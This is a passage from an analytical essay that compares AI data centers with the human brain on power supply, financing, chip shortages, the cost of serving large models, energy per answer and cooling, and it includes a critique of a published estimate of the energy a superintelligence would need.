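Growth has to slow long before that, because other people need electricity too. At the same pace, a single site would reach 37 GW by the end of 2030, or about 9 percent of the US total. Gaffney reports that all US data centers now use 4 to 5 percent, and that the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, projects 9 to 17 percent by 2030. So one site would need at least half of the power the institute expects all US data centers combined to use. *AI data center power demand will double by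 2030* (Morales, 2026) summarizes an International Energy Agency report that found power supply was barely keeping up with AI data centers. The agency expects their total demand to double in the time it would take the record site to grow thirtyfold. Those two trends can't both last, because the record site's demand is part of that total and can't exceed it.

The sites now under construction fall short of the trend. The largest that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If today's record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 4,200 MW by then. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch lists only projects where construction has started. Colossus 2 went from bare ground to 946 MW in 15 months, so someone could still start a bigger site and finish it in time.

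At present, the national electricity supply hardly constrains a single data center. Colossus 2's computers use about 0.3 percent of US electricity, while a brain uses 20 percent of the resting body's energy. If a data center's share came near the brain's, its owner would have to find new supply or take electricity from other users, just as the evolution of larger brains required more food or less energy for other organs.

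Computing can also grow faster than power. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. If this trend and the power trend are both right, the computing done per watt doubles about every 23 months. The largest site could then double its computing about every two years without more electricity, as long as its owner kept replacing the chips.

### Money and consent

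Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 imply a cost of about $38 million per megawatt, most of it presumably for chips. At that price, the 37 GW site of 2030 would cost $1.4 trillion, and a site that used all of the country's electricity would cost $16 trillion.

Epoch calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of the biggest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. But Epoch had concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

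Both could be right, because lenders can keep lending for some time before they find out whether the loans were wise. Cleanview estimates revenue of $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a site that costs $38 million per megawatt would take about three to four years to earn back its price, not counting the cost of gas or staff. That's attractive to lenders if the chips stay useful for six years, but much less so if better ones make them obsolete in three. If lenders lost confidence, construction could stop even if gas were still plentiful.

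Local consent is harder to get. In November 2026, US voters opposed data centers in nearly all local ballots on the subject. Opinion had already been moving that way. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March in which 71 percent of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area. It also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent by the summer. In Southaven, Gaffney met families who live with the turbines' constant drone, which a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce. One neighbor told her that she and her husband couldn't afford to move.

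A vote can set a fixed limit in one town, but the company can get around it by paying to build somewhere else. SpaceXAI burns its gas in one state and uses the electricity in another, and Epoch suspects that it chose Mississippi to get faster approval. Moving gets more expensive as more places object. In New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on very large data centers in July, the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club are suing over a 500 MW project near the tribe's land, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. The same page reports that Panthalassa has raised $250 million for floating data centers that run on wave power in the Pacific. Building there avoids objections from neighbors, but probably no one would choose the open ocean if land and grid power were easy to get.

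### Horinger, where the electricity is ready first

China is in nearly the opposite position. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of its power supply as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. But China lacks chips, because US export controls keep the best ones out and hold back its own chip industry.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated from the rooftop cooling equipment that four finished buildings could support 286 MW of computers. They inferred from Huawei's sales that the racks would hold about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range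 of 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity at the time, and it is between 5 and 6 percent of Epoch's late-November figure for Colossus 2, 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the power in use as 170 MW and the cost as $6.4 billion. That is almost exactly what Colossus 2 cost per megawatt, but about two and a half times as much per unit of computing, because each chip is slower and less energy-efficient. To match Colossus 2 with the same equipment, Huawei would need about 3,100 MW, which China might well be able to supply. Huawei would also need about 1.9 million 910C chips, but it had sold only 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

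The evidence for a chip shortage at Horinger is indirect. Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips partly from the power, so we can't use their count to work out how much power is unused. About 76 percent of the racks in the district are reportedly in use, which is consistent with a shortage but doesn't prove one. The evidence for a shortage across China is stronger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is building a site in the same region that could eventually draw a gigawatt, and TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule for the site's first 160,000 chips depends on how fast Huawei can make them.

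More electricity doesn't give China more computing without the chips, just as more food would not have given our ancestors larger brains without the genes to grow them. In five years, either country could be short of the other resource instead.

### Would a superintelligence need more power than there is?

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan think the energy problem is far worse than a queue for grid connections. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* they estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

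$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}} \times f \times G \times s$$

The first is the power of one brain, which they take to be 12 watts. Next, f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, which they set at the world population of 8 billion. Finally, s is the factor by which it has to surpass that combined intelligence, and they choose 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

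The estimate depends almost entirely on f, which is based on figures from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. The project's computers drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so the same simulation would need 2.7 gigawatts and would run about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Correcting for the speed gives an f of 2.7 × 10¹³. By this estimate, the superintelligence would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States (1.2 × 10¹² watts). A machine that only had to surpass a single person would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity.

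Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, but Stiefel and Coggan use 9 × 10⁸, so f is about four times too high on their own figures. This error is negligible next to trillions, but it matters for a more optimistic case in the preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. In that case, they suppose that a machine could do what one brain does without copying its biology, and that this would save a factor of 1,000. They get 10¹³ watts, about eight times US capacity. But the simulation runs 300,000 times slower than real time in the preprint and 30,000 times slower in the published version. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the published figure is right. Correcting this lowers the optimistic estimate to just under US capacity, and correcting the factor of four as well lowers it to about a fifth of US capacity. Stiefel and Coggan claim that any reasonable assumptions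 lead to a figure orders of magnitude above the supply of a large industrial nation, but their own optimistic assumptions do not lead to one that high.

The more serious problem is that the energy a chip uses to simulate a brain's molecules doesn't measure how efficiently a chip could do the brain's job. Stiefel and Coggan defend the comparison by arguing that a machine as intelligent as a brain must do the same amount of computation, however it works, just as a car and an ox do the same work when they pull the same cart.

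The comparison can also favor computers. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head. At 20 watts, that is 200 joules for one multiplication. In August 2026 Colossus 2 could do 2.2 × 10²¹ simple operations a second on 946 MW, or about 2.3 × 10¹² per joule. By this method computers are hundreds of trillions of times more efficient than brains, but that is no more believable as a general measure than the comparison that favors brains.

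Chess is a useful test of the equal-computation premise. Stiefel and Coggan accept that computers may have reached superhuman ability at chess, and no computer did so by simulating a grandmaster's neurons. They reply that chess is a highly formal game, quite unlike finding one's way in the real world. That's true, but they still have to show that real-world tasks require as much computation as a brain performs when chess did not, and they mostly assume it.

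The equation can be updated for today's chips. Colossus 2 is about 400 times more efficient than the Blue Brain computers, which performed about 5.4 × 10⁹ operations per joule. Part of this gain comes from using 8-bit numbers, which are too coarse for many scientific simulations. Carlsmith's estimates of the computation needed to match a brain can replace the simulation. He estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough and gives 10²¹ as a cautious upper figure. The table keeps Stiefel and Coggan's factor of 3 and assumes that the chips run at full speed, which they never quite do.

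| Basis for the estimate | Power to surpass one person | Power to surpass 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts | 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts |
| Carlsmith's 10²¹ FLOP per second | 1.3 × 10⁹ watts | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ watts |
| Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 1,300 watts | 1.0 × 10¹³ watts |

On Carlsmith's lower number, a machine that surpasses one person threefold would use about as much power as a hair dryer. On the higher number, it would use as much as all of Colossus 2. Surpassing all of humanity at once would take more than eight times US generating capacity even on the lower number, so Stiefel and Coggan are right that nobody could power such a machine with today's chips. But that is a strange requirement, because most people who worry about superintelligence would also count a few million copies of a machine that could out-think any one person. On the lower number,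 those copies would need only a few gigawatts in total.

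## Running cost: the upkeep of a brain and the price of serving a large model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025 and shut it down that July. The company had already paid for the training, and storing the parameters costs almost nothing, so shutting the model down could save only the cost of running it.

### GPT-4.5

In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (27 February 2025), OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" but did not give its number of parameters. Its price gives a rough idea of its size. Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software pay by the token. *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, also from OpenAI, lists $75 per million tokens the model reads and $150 per million it writes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) gives $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's widely used model at the time.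 A 300-word answer therefore cost about 6 cents to write with GPT-4.5 and 0.4 cents with GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 wasn't necessarily 15 times as large, because a price includes profit and also depends on how many chips the seller can spare. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of GPT-4.5, a 'Different Kind of Intelligence'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was out of GPUs and would at first offer the model only to Pro subscribers.

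OpenAI warned when it launched GPT-4.5 that it might not keep the model in the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company gave developers notice on 14 April and ended their access on 14 July, four and a half months after the release. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement, which cost $2 per million input tokens.

In a notice quoted in the developer forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, OpenAI justified the removal by saying that GPT-4.1 did better on several benchmarks, responded faster and cost less. According to a spokesperson cited by Techzine, OpenAI also wanted to prioritize developing future models. GPUs were scarce, and a chip that was serving GPT-4.5 couldn't help to train its successor. One developer in the thread disagreed with the decision and would have paid even more for GPT-4.5 "because it is far far better".

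### Why a larger network costs more per token

To write one token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory and do one multiplication and one addition with it. It has to fetch them all again for the next token, because that token depends on the one before. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip does two operations for every byte it fetches. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's guide, says chips are built to do 200 to 300 operations per byte. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits are therefore idle about 99 percent of the time.

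This imbalance has grown. Wing VC estimates that peak computing speed rose roughly 60,000-fold over two decades while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold, which supports Dettmers's point that data movement has sped up much less than arithmetic. Bandwidth is still rising, though. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second for Nvidia's H100, 4.8 for the H200 and 8 for the newer B200.

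Take a network of 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, on a single H200. The chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the network fits. Reading it once takes

$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{4{,}800\ \text{GB per second}} \approx 0.015\ \text{seconds}$$

and a single user gets about 69 tokens per second, or some 50 words. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, which is an assumed price, a million tokens cost $12.

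Now suppose that a hundred people use the chip at once. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all hundred conversations, which engineers call batching. It also has to read a cache for each user, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. In a network with the layout of Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model, an 8-bit cache takes about 0.16 megabytes per token of conversation. A hundred conversations of 1,000 tokens each add 16 gigabytes to what the chip has to read.

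| | One user | A hundred users |
|---|---|---|
| Data read per step | 70 GB | 86 GB |
| Time per step | 15 milliseconds | 18 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for each user | 69 | 56 |
| Tokens per second in total | 69 | about 5,600 |
| Chip rental per million tokens | $12 | $0.15 |

Each user waits slightly longer, and each token costs one-eightieth as much.

By Wing VC's figures, batching reaches a limit at around 100 to 150 users, when the arithmetic circuits are fully occupied and each further user adds computing time. Long conversations are a bigger problem. At 100,000 tokens, which an AI agent working through many documents can easily reach, each user's cache takes up 16 gigabytes. The H200 has room for only four such users alongside the parameters, so batching saves much less.

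The rental figures also assume that a hundred people are using the same model at once. An expensive model attracts fewer customers, which makes each batch smaller and each token more expensive to produce. OpenAI hasn't said whether this happened with GPT-4.5, but it is a problem for any very large model that few people will pay for.

A network ten times as large would need at least five H200s just to hold its parameters, and about ten times as much chip time to read them for each step, unless it was a mixture-of-experts model. Spreading a network over more chips can keep it fast, since each chip reads only a share of the parameters, but the extra chips cost money. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic charges twice as much per token for a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly.

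### How expected use changes the best size

The compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the cost of training alone. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, asked what happens when the developer also counts the cost of serving the model. The total computation is then

$$C = 6ND + 2NT$$

where N and D are the parameters and training tokens, as before, and T is the number of tokens that the model will process for its users before it retires. The developer looks for the N and D that make C as small as possible while still reaching a given error. A smaller network makes both terms cheaper per token, but it needs more training text to reach the same error, so D has to rise.

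This example uses the scaling law with the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366). All three networks reach the same error, and the last four columns are in units of 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training only | With 1 trillion tokens served | With 10 trillion | With 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 20 | 146 |
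| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 15 | 78 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 31 | 31 | 34 | 66 |

The largest network requires the least total computation if it will get little use. At 10 trillion tokens, the middle one requires the least. That is roughly what ten million people would use in a year if each got 2,000 words a day. At 100 trillion tokens, the smallest requires the least, even though training it takes five times as much computation as training the largest.

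A developer can't keep shrinking the network indefinitely. Below about 11 billion parameters, the error due to limited size alone exceeds the total error allowed, and no amount of training text can make up for it. The smallest network in the table also needs almost twice as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.

Sardana and colleagues concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the original rule recommends. They trained 47 models to check whether the scaling law still works far above the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. These models were small, so it's less certain that a large one would behave the same way.

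The formula probably understates the case for small networks, because it treats all FLOP as equally expensive. Chips serving users spend more of their time waiting for memory than chips in a training run do, so each useful operation costs more. The arrangement of a model's layers also matters, not just its number of parameters. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found that it could make response times differ by a factor of up to 3.5 between models of the same size.

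### What a neuron costs

In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested whether neurons use more energy in larger animals' brains. She divided published measurements of brain glucose use by the number of neurons in six species of rodents and primates. Energy use per neuron varied by only about 40 percent between species, although a human has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse. She estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. At that rate, a human brain would use roughly 500 kilocalories a day, somewhat more than the 400 implied by a power of 20 watts.

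The average comes from only six species, and it combines neurons that use very different amounts of energy. A neuron in the cortex uses at least ten times as much as one in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the head that contains most of our neurons. But as long as the mix of neurons stays the same, a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its size, much as a network's cost per token does.

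Most of the brain's energy goes to keeping neurons ready to fire and to activity that never stops, even during sleep. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed measurements of the brain at rest and at work and estimated that effortful thinking raises its energy use by only about 5 percent. For a brain that uses 20 watts at rest, that means about one extra watt while doing hard mathematics.

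A brain uses energy continuously, whereas a network uses it mainly when processing tokens. A brain starts to die after a few minutes without oxygen, but OpenAI could store GPT-4.5's parameters on an unplugged disk for ten years without losing any of them. Chips that hold a model in memory do draw some power between requests, but their owner can load a different model onto them, whereas a sleeping person's visual cortex can't be used by anyone else.

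A brain also serves only one person. If extra neurons used another hundred kilocalories a day, the early human who had them needed to benefit enough to make up for the extra food. A company can spread the cost of a larger network over millions of people, each of whom may gain only a little from it, so this limit on brain size doesn't apply to artificial networks.

But heavy use is a disadvantage for large networks. A large brain uses almost no extra energy when it works harder, so an animal gets more out of feeding it the more it thinks. With a network, every additional token adds to the running cost, and each token costs more on a larger network. This is why the cheapest network in the example above gets smaller as the number of users grows.

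### Energy per answer

If the H200 in the earlier example draws its maximum of 700 watts, a 300-word answer of 400 tokens takes about 4,100 joules (1.1 watt-hours) with one user and about 50 joules with a hundred users. A brain uses 4,100 joules in three and a half minutes and 50 joules in two and a half seconds.

Google reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. This figure includes cooling and machines on standby, which the example leaves out. A person who takes ten minutes to write 300 words uses about 12,000 joules of brain energy, 14 times as much as the median prompt. But only about 600 of those joules are due to the effort of writing, which is less than Google's figure. The brain would have used the rest anyway. Whether the person or the machine is more efficient at writing a short answer therefore depends on whether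 the comparison includes that baseline energy.

### Longer reasoning instead of a larger network

GPT-4.5 answered at once, while a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long. For the same amount of computation, a network one-tenth the size can write ten times as many tokens. A developer can use the extra tokens to check a calculation or to try a second method when the first one fails.

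OpenAI published percentage scores that allow a comparison. It had released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, a month before GPT-4.5.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
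| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so the extra spending on training did bring some improvement. The small reasoning model still did far better in mathematics, and far worse at recalling facts. Its weaker recall makes sense, because a network has to store facts in its parameters. Thinking for longer can help a model find a proof, but not the date of an obscure battle that it never stored, unless it can look the date up.

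The two models also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test size against reasoning. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment with mathematics problems in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. Extra computation at answer time let a small model beat one 14 times as large on problems the small model could already sometimes solve, but using the computation for more training worked better on the hardest problems.

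Today's developers can buy either. The programmer Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists what each drawing cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's flagship and Sol is its cheaper model, at a quarter of the price per token. Astra's pelican cost 11.55 cents at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum. At Astra's output price that's an increase from about 2,900 tokens to about 22,000. Sol's pelican at maximum effort cost 13.69 cents. For about the same money, a customer can have either the expensive model after a little thought or the cheap one after a lot. (The most expensive pelican also has the most detailed feathers.)

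Reasoning also takes time, because the chip must write each token before it can start the next. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's strongest public model, at maximum effort, takes an average of 44 minutes and costs an average of $26.54 per task in the firm's tests. The model wrote 275 million tokens across all the tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million for the other models in the comparison. Long reasoning increases T in the formula for total computation, so a company whose models reason at length for every customer has an even stronger reason to keep the network small.

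### What the largest models cost in 2026

The most expensive widely sold models now cost much less per token than GPT-4.5 did. *Claude Fable*, from Anthropic, lists Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at $10 for input and $50 for output, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Astra in September. Both companies cut those prices by a fifth in November. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the prices of the smaller GPT-6 models.

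| Model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

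Very large training runs have come back, but very large models may not have. According to a Chinese news report on the launch, *“欢迎进入AGI时代”！OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra* (李丹, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs and priced it at about 2.5 times the price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training", the stage in which a network learns to predict text, along with other methods. But a company can spend a large training budget on more text or more practice at reasoning instead of more parameters, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the size of these models in its announcements.

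The lower prices don't settle the question either, because a network as large as GPT-4.5 would be cheaper to serve today. A B200 reads its memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100, and a mixture-of-experts design would reduce how much it has to read. The expensive top tier has clearly returned, though. When OpenAI introduced the three models, Astra cost five times as much as Sol and a hundred times as much as Luna, and this time the company has kept selling it. Presumably enough customers think the extra ability is worth the extra price, and fewer thought so of GPT-4.5.

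### The falling cost of a given result

Developers care more about the price of a finished task than the price of a token. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. Scoring 75 percent on GPQA, the science exam in the table of scores above, cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents per question.

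GPT-4.5 scored 71.4 percent on that exam, slightly below Luna. If it wrote 300 words for each answer, its output alone would have cost 6 cents per question, 150 times as much as Luna cost.

Cost falls fastest for new results. The rate is 75-fold per year when a model first reaches a given score and 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early drop comes from lower profit, and the technology improves more slowly than the price falls.

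In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asks about a distortion in the other direction, that AI companies may be selling below cost, since they have made heavy losses with investors' money. This could greatly affect the annual rate, but it can't explain most of the fall in the GPQA example. If Luna sold for half its running cost and the earlier model sold at cost, the real fall would still be more than 350-fold. Another commenter, Mira, points out that practical work also includes failed attempts and human checking, and expects the cost of the whole job to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

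Better chips explain only part of the fall in price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, in an estimate that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Much of that growth comes from buying more chips, so the gain per chip must be smaller. Most of a 13-fold annual fall must therefore come from other sources, such as smaller networks trained for longer, better serving software and thinner profit margins. OpenAI credits improvements in inference and caching for the low prices of Sol and Luna. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models that can run on a single consumer GPU are at most about a year behind the frontier.

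Brains have had no comparable gain in efficiency. If energy use per neuron is as constant as Herculano-Houzel's figures suggest, it did not fall substantially between mouse and human, and each neuron our ancestors added needed about as much energy as the ones they already had.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) observes that the price of a given level of performance has fallen, while the cost of running frontier models has risen because they now do much more inference for each task. Companies have spent the savings on longer reasoning, much as Yudkowsky thinks our ancestors used theirs to grow larger brains.

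## Heat: a brain cooled by blood and a chip cooled by water

Nearly all the power a computer draws ends up as heat, as it does in a brain. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which went on sale in 2026, give off too much heat for air cooling. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, presents Rubin as the first generation to cool every component with liquid. That liquid can enter the rack at up to 45 °C.

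### From the transistor to the outdoor air

A transistor gives off a little heat each time it switches. The heat spreads through the silicon and crosses a thin layer of filler into a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. The coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol, and it leaves the plate about 10 °C warmer than it entered. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop of water, which carries it outside to dry coolers, large radiators that release the heat into the air.

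Heat only flows from warmer things to cooler ones, so each of these steps uses up some degrees. For the chip itself,

$$T_{\text{chip}} = T_{\text{coolant}} + P \times R$$

where P is the chip's power and R is the number of degrees it warms for each watt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a rating of 2,300 watts per GPU, up from 1,800. If the chip must stay below 90 °C (an assumed limit), coolant at 45 °C leaves 45 degrees to spend, so R can be at most 0.02 °C per watt. Coolant at 25 °C would leave 65 degrees, and a worse cold plate would do.

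Warm coolant makes the cold plate harder to design, but it takes less energy to cool once it leaves the chips. If the outside air is at 35 °C, coolant that returns at 55 °C can release its heat to that air using only fans and pumps. If the chips needed coolant at 20 °C, the data center would have to run a chiller, which is a large refrigerator, to move heat from the cold water into the warmer air. According to Parker, cooling has historically taken up to 40 percent of a data center's electricity, and a 50-megawatt site can save over $4 million a year by switching to liquid cooling.

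That saving is small for a site that would cost almost $2 billion at Colossus 2's price per megawatt. By Cleanview's estimate of revenue, moving a single megawatt of the freed power from chillers to computers would bring in more than twice as much each year as that saving.

The saving depends on the weather. Parker writes that even in warmer climates the chillers may run only a few days a year. According to Nvidia's more cautious technical documentation, a site in Ireland would need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, but a site in Arizona would need it for much of the year, with chillers in the worst heat.

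The same documentation rates a Rubin rack, with its 72 GPUs, at 227 kilowatts. Nearly 6 liters of coolant must flow through the rack every second to carry that heat away with a 10 °C rise, enough to fill a bathtub in half a minute. Rack power is still rising. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, gives 600 kilowatts for Nvidia's delayed Kyber rack, and *China writes its first national liquid-cooling standard as AI racks approach 1MW* (Li, 2026) puts the next threshold at one megawatt. Cooling a one-megawatt rack would take about 25 liters a second, which pumps and pipes can deliver, though it costs more.

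### Blood as a coolant

A brain produces much less heat for its size than a rack of AI chips. A 20-watt brain gives off about 15 watts per liter, while a Rubin rack that takes up 1,500 liters, roughly the size of a large wardrobe, gives off about 150 watts per liter. The difference is far larger per unit of surface area. If the silicon in one Rubin GPU covers 16 square centimeters, it has to shed about 140 watts per square centimeter. A sphere with the brain's volume has a surface of about 590 square centimeters, so it would shed the brain's 20 watts at about 0.03 watts per square centimeter, some 4,000 times less.

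Even so, a brain would soon overheat without its coolant. *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* puts the heat at 0.66 joules per minute for each gram of tissue, which comes to about 15 watts for a whole brain, and names the circulation as the main way out. *Heat, Hydration and the Human Brain, Heart and Skeletal Muscles* gives a resting blood flow of about 750 milliliters a minute, 15 percent of what the heart pumps. A milliliter of blood takes up about 3.8 joules for each degree it warms. At 20 watts, then, blood should leave the brain about 0.4 °C warmer than it arrived:

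$$\frac{20\ \text{W}}{12.5\ \text{mL/s} \times 3.8\ \text{J/mL·°C}} \approx 0.4\ \text{°C}$$

Per watt, the brain uses about 25 times as much coolant as the rack does. It needs more because blood arrives already at body temperature and the tissue can't get much hotter. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, puts the limit for mammals at about 42 °C, above which damage to neurons and synapses becomes irreversible. So brain tissue can be only about 5 degrees hotter than the blood that cools it, compared with 45 degrees for the chip and its coolant in the example.

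In *A daily temperature rhythm in the human brain predicts survival*, Rzechorzek, Thrippleton and colleagues (2022) scanned 40 healthy adults in the morning, afternoon and late evening, using magnetic resonance signals to infer brain temperature. Readings ranged from 36.1 to 40.9 °C and averaged 38.5 °C. Deep regions were warmest, and the whole brain was coolest at night.

The average brain temperature in the scans was 2.5 °C above the temperature under the tongue, which is hard to reconcile with blood warming by only 0.4 °C as it passes through the brain. Part of the gap may arise because the mouth is cooler than the blood leaving the heart. In 114 patients with brain injuries who had probes placed directly in the brain tissue, the brain was only 1 °C warmer than the body. The scans are good evidence that temperature varies within the brain and over the day, but their highest absolute readings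 may be less reliable.

### Does heat limit the size of a brain?

Karbowski asked this directly, with a model in which neurons produce heat and both blood and scalp remove it. Deep inside a large brain, the temperature settles at approximately

$$T_{\text{brain}} = T_{\text{blood}} + \frac{\text{heat per cm}^3}{c \times \text{blood flow per cm}^3}$$

where c is the heat that a cubic centimeter of blood takes up per degree. The size of the brain doesn't appear in the formula. A brain with twice the volume produces twice the heat, but if it also gets twice the blood, it stays at the same temperature. Karbowski finds the thermal properties of mouse and elephant brains rather similar, although they differ in size by a factor of about 10,000, and concludes that size is not critical to thermal safety.

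The model also suggests that heat limits how thin nerve fibers can be. Thinner fibers have more surface for their volume, so the pumps in their membranes work harder and give off more heat. But the thinnest fibers that heat would allow are at least ten times thinner than those anatomists find, so brains aren't close to this limit either.

The body can easily shed the heat from a bigger brain. According to *Brain temperature and its role in physiology and pathophysiology*, sweating during hard exercise can shed more than a kilowatt, so the brain's 20 watts are about 2 percent of what the skin can handle. Blood flow is a tighter constraint. A brain ten times as large, with the same flow per gram, would need 7.5 liters a minute, but the heart pumps only about 5 at rest. The larger brain would need most of that blood for oxygen, regardless of cooling.

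Hot weather makes the brain harder to cool, because the skin needs blood too. Ito and Shibasaki (2026), in *Cerebrovascular regulation during heat stress*, explain that hot surroundings can warm the brain while reducing the blood flow that cools it. *Physiological Function during Exercise and Environmental Stress in Humans* reports that when people exercise in heat their bodies can't keep up with, the brain's blood flow drops by about 20 percent and its heat removal by about 30 percent. The brain also makes more heat, about 6 percent more for each degree that body temperature rises, by one measurement in *Brain strain*. That review also cites an experiment in which blood flow rose by 10 percent instead, so both the size and the direction of heat's effect on blood flow depend on how researchers test it.

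In *Brain evolution in Homo*, the anthropologist Dean Falk (1990) proposed the "radiator" hypothesis, that a network of small veins through the skull helped cool our ancestors' brains as they walked and possibly ran in the African heat. Under this hypothesis, the cooling removed a limit on brain growth. Skulls preserve the holes that such veins pass through, and in the line leading to humans, those holes became more common as brains grew. In the robust australopithecines, a side branch with heavy jaws, the network was missing and brains stayed small.

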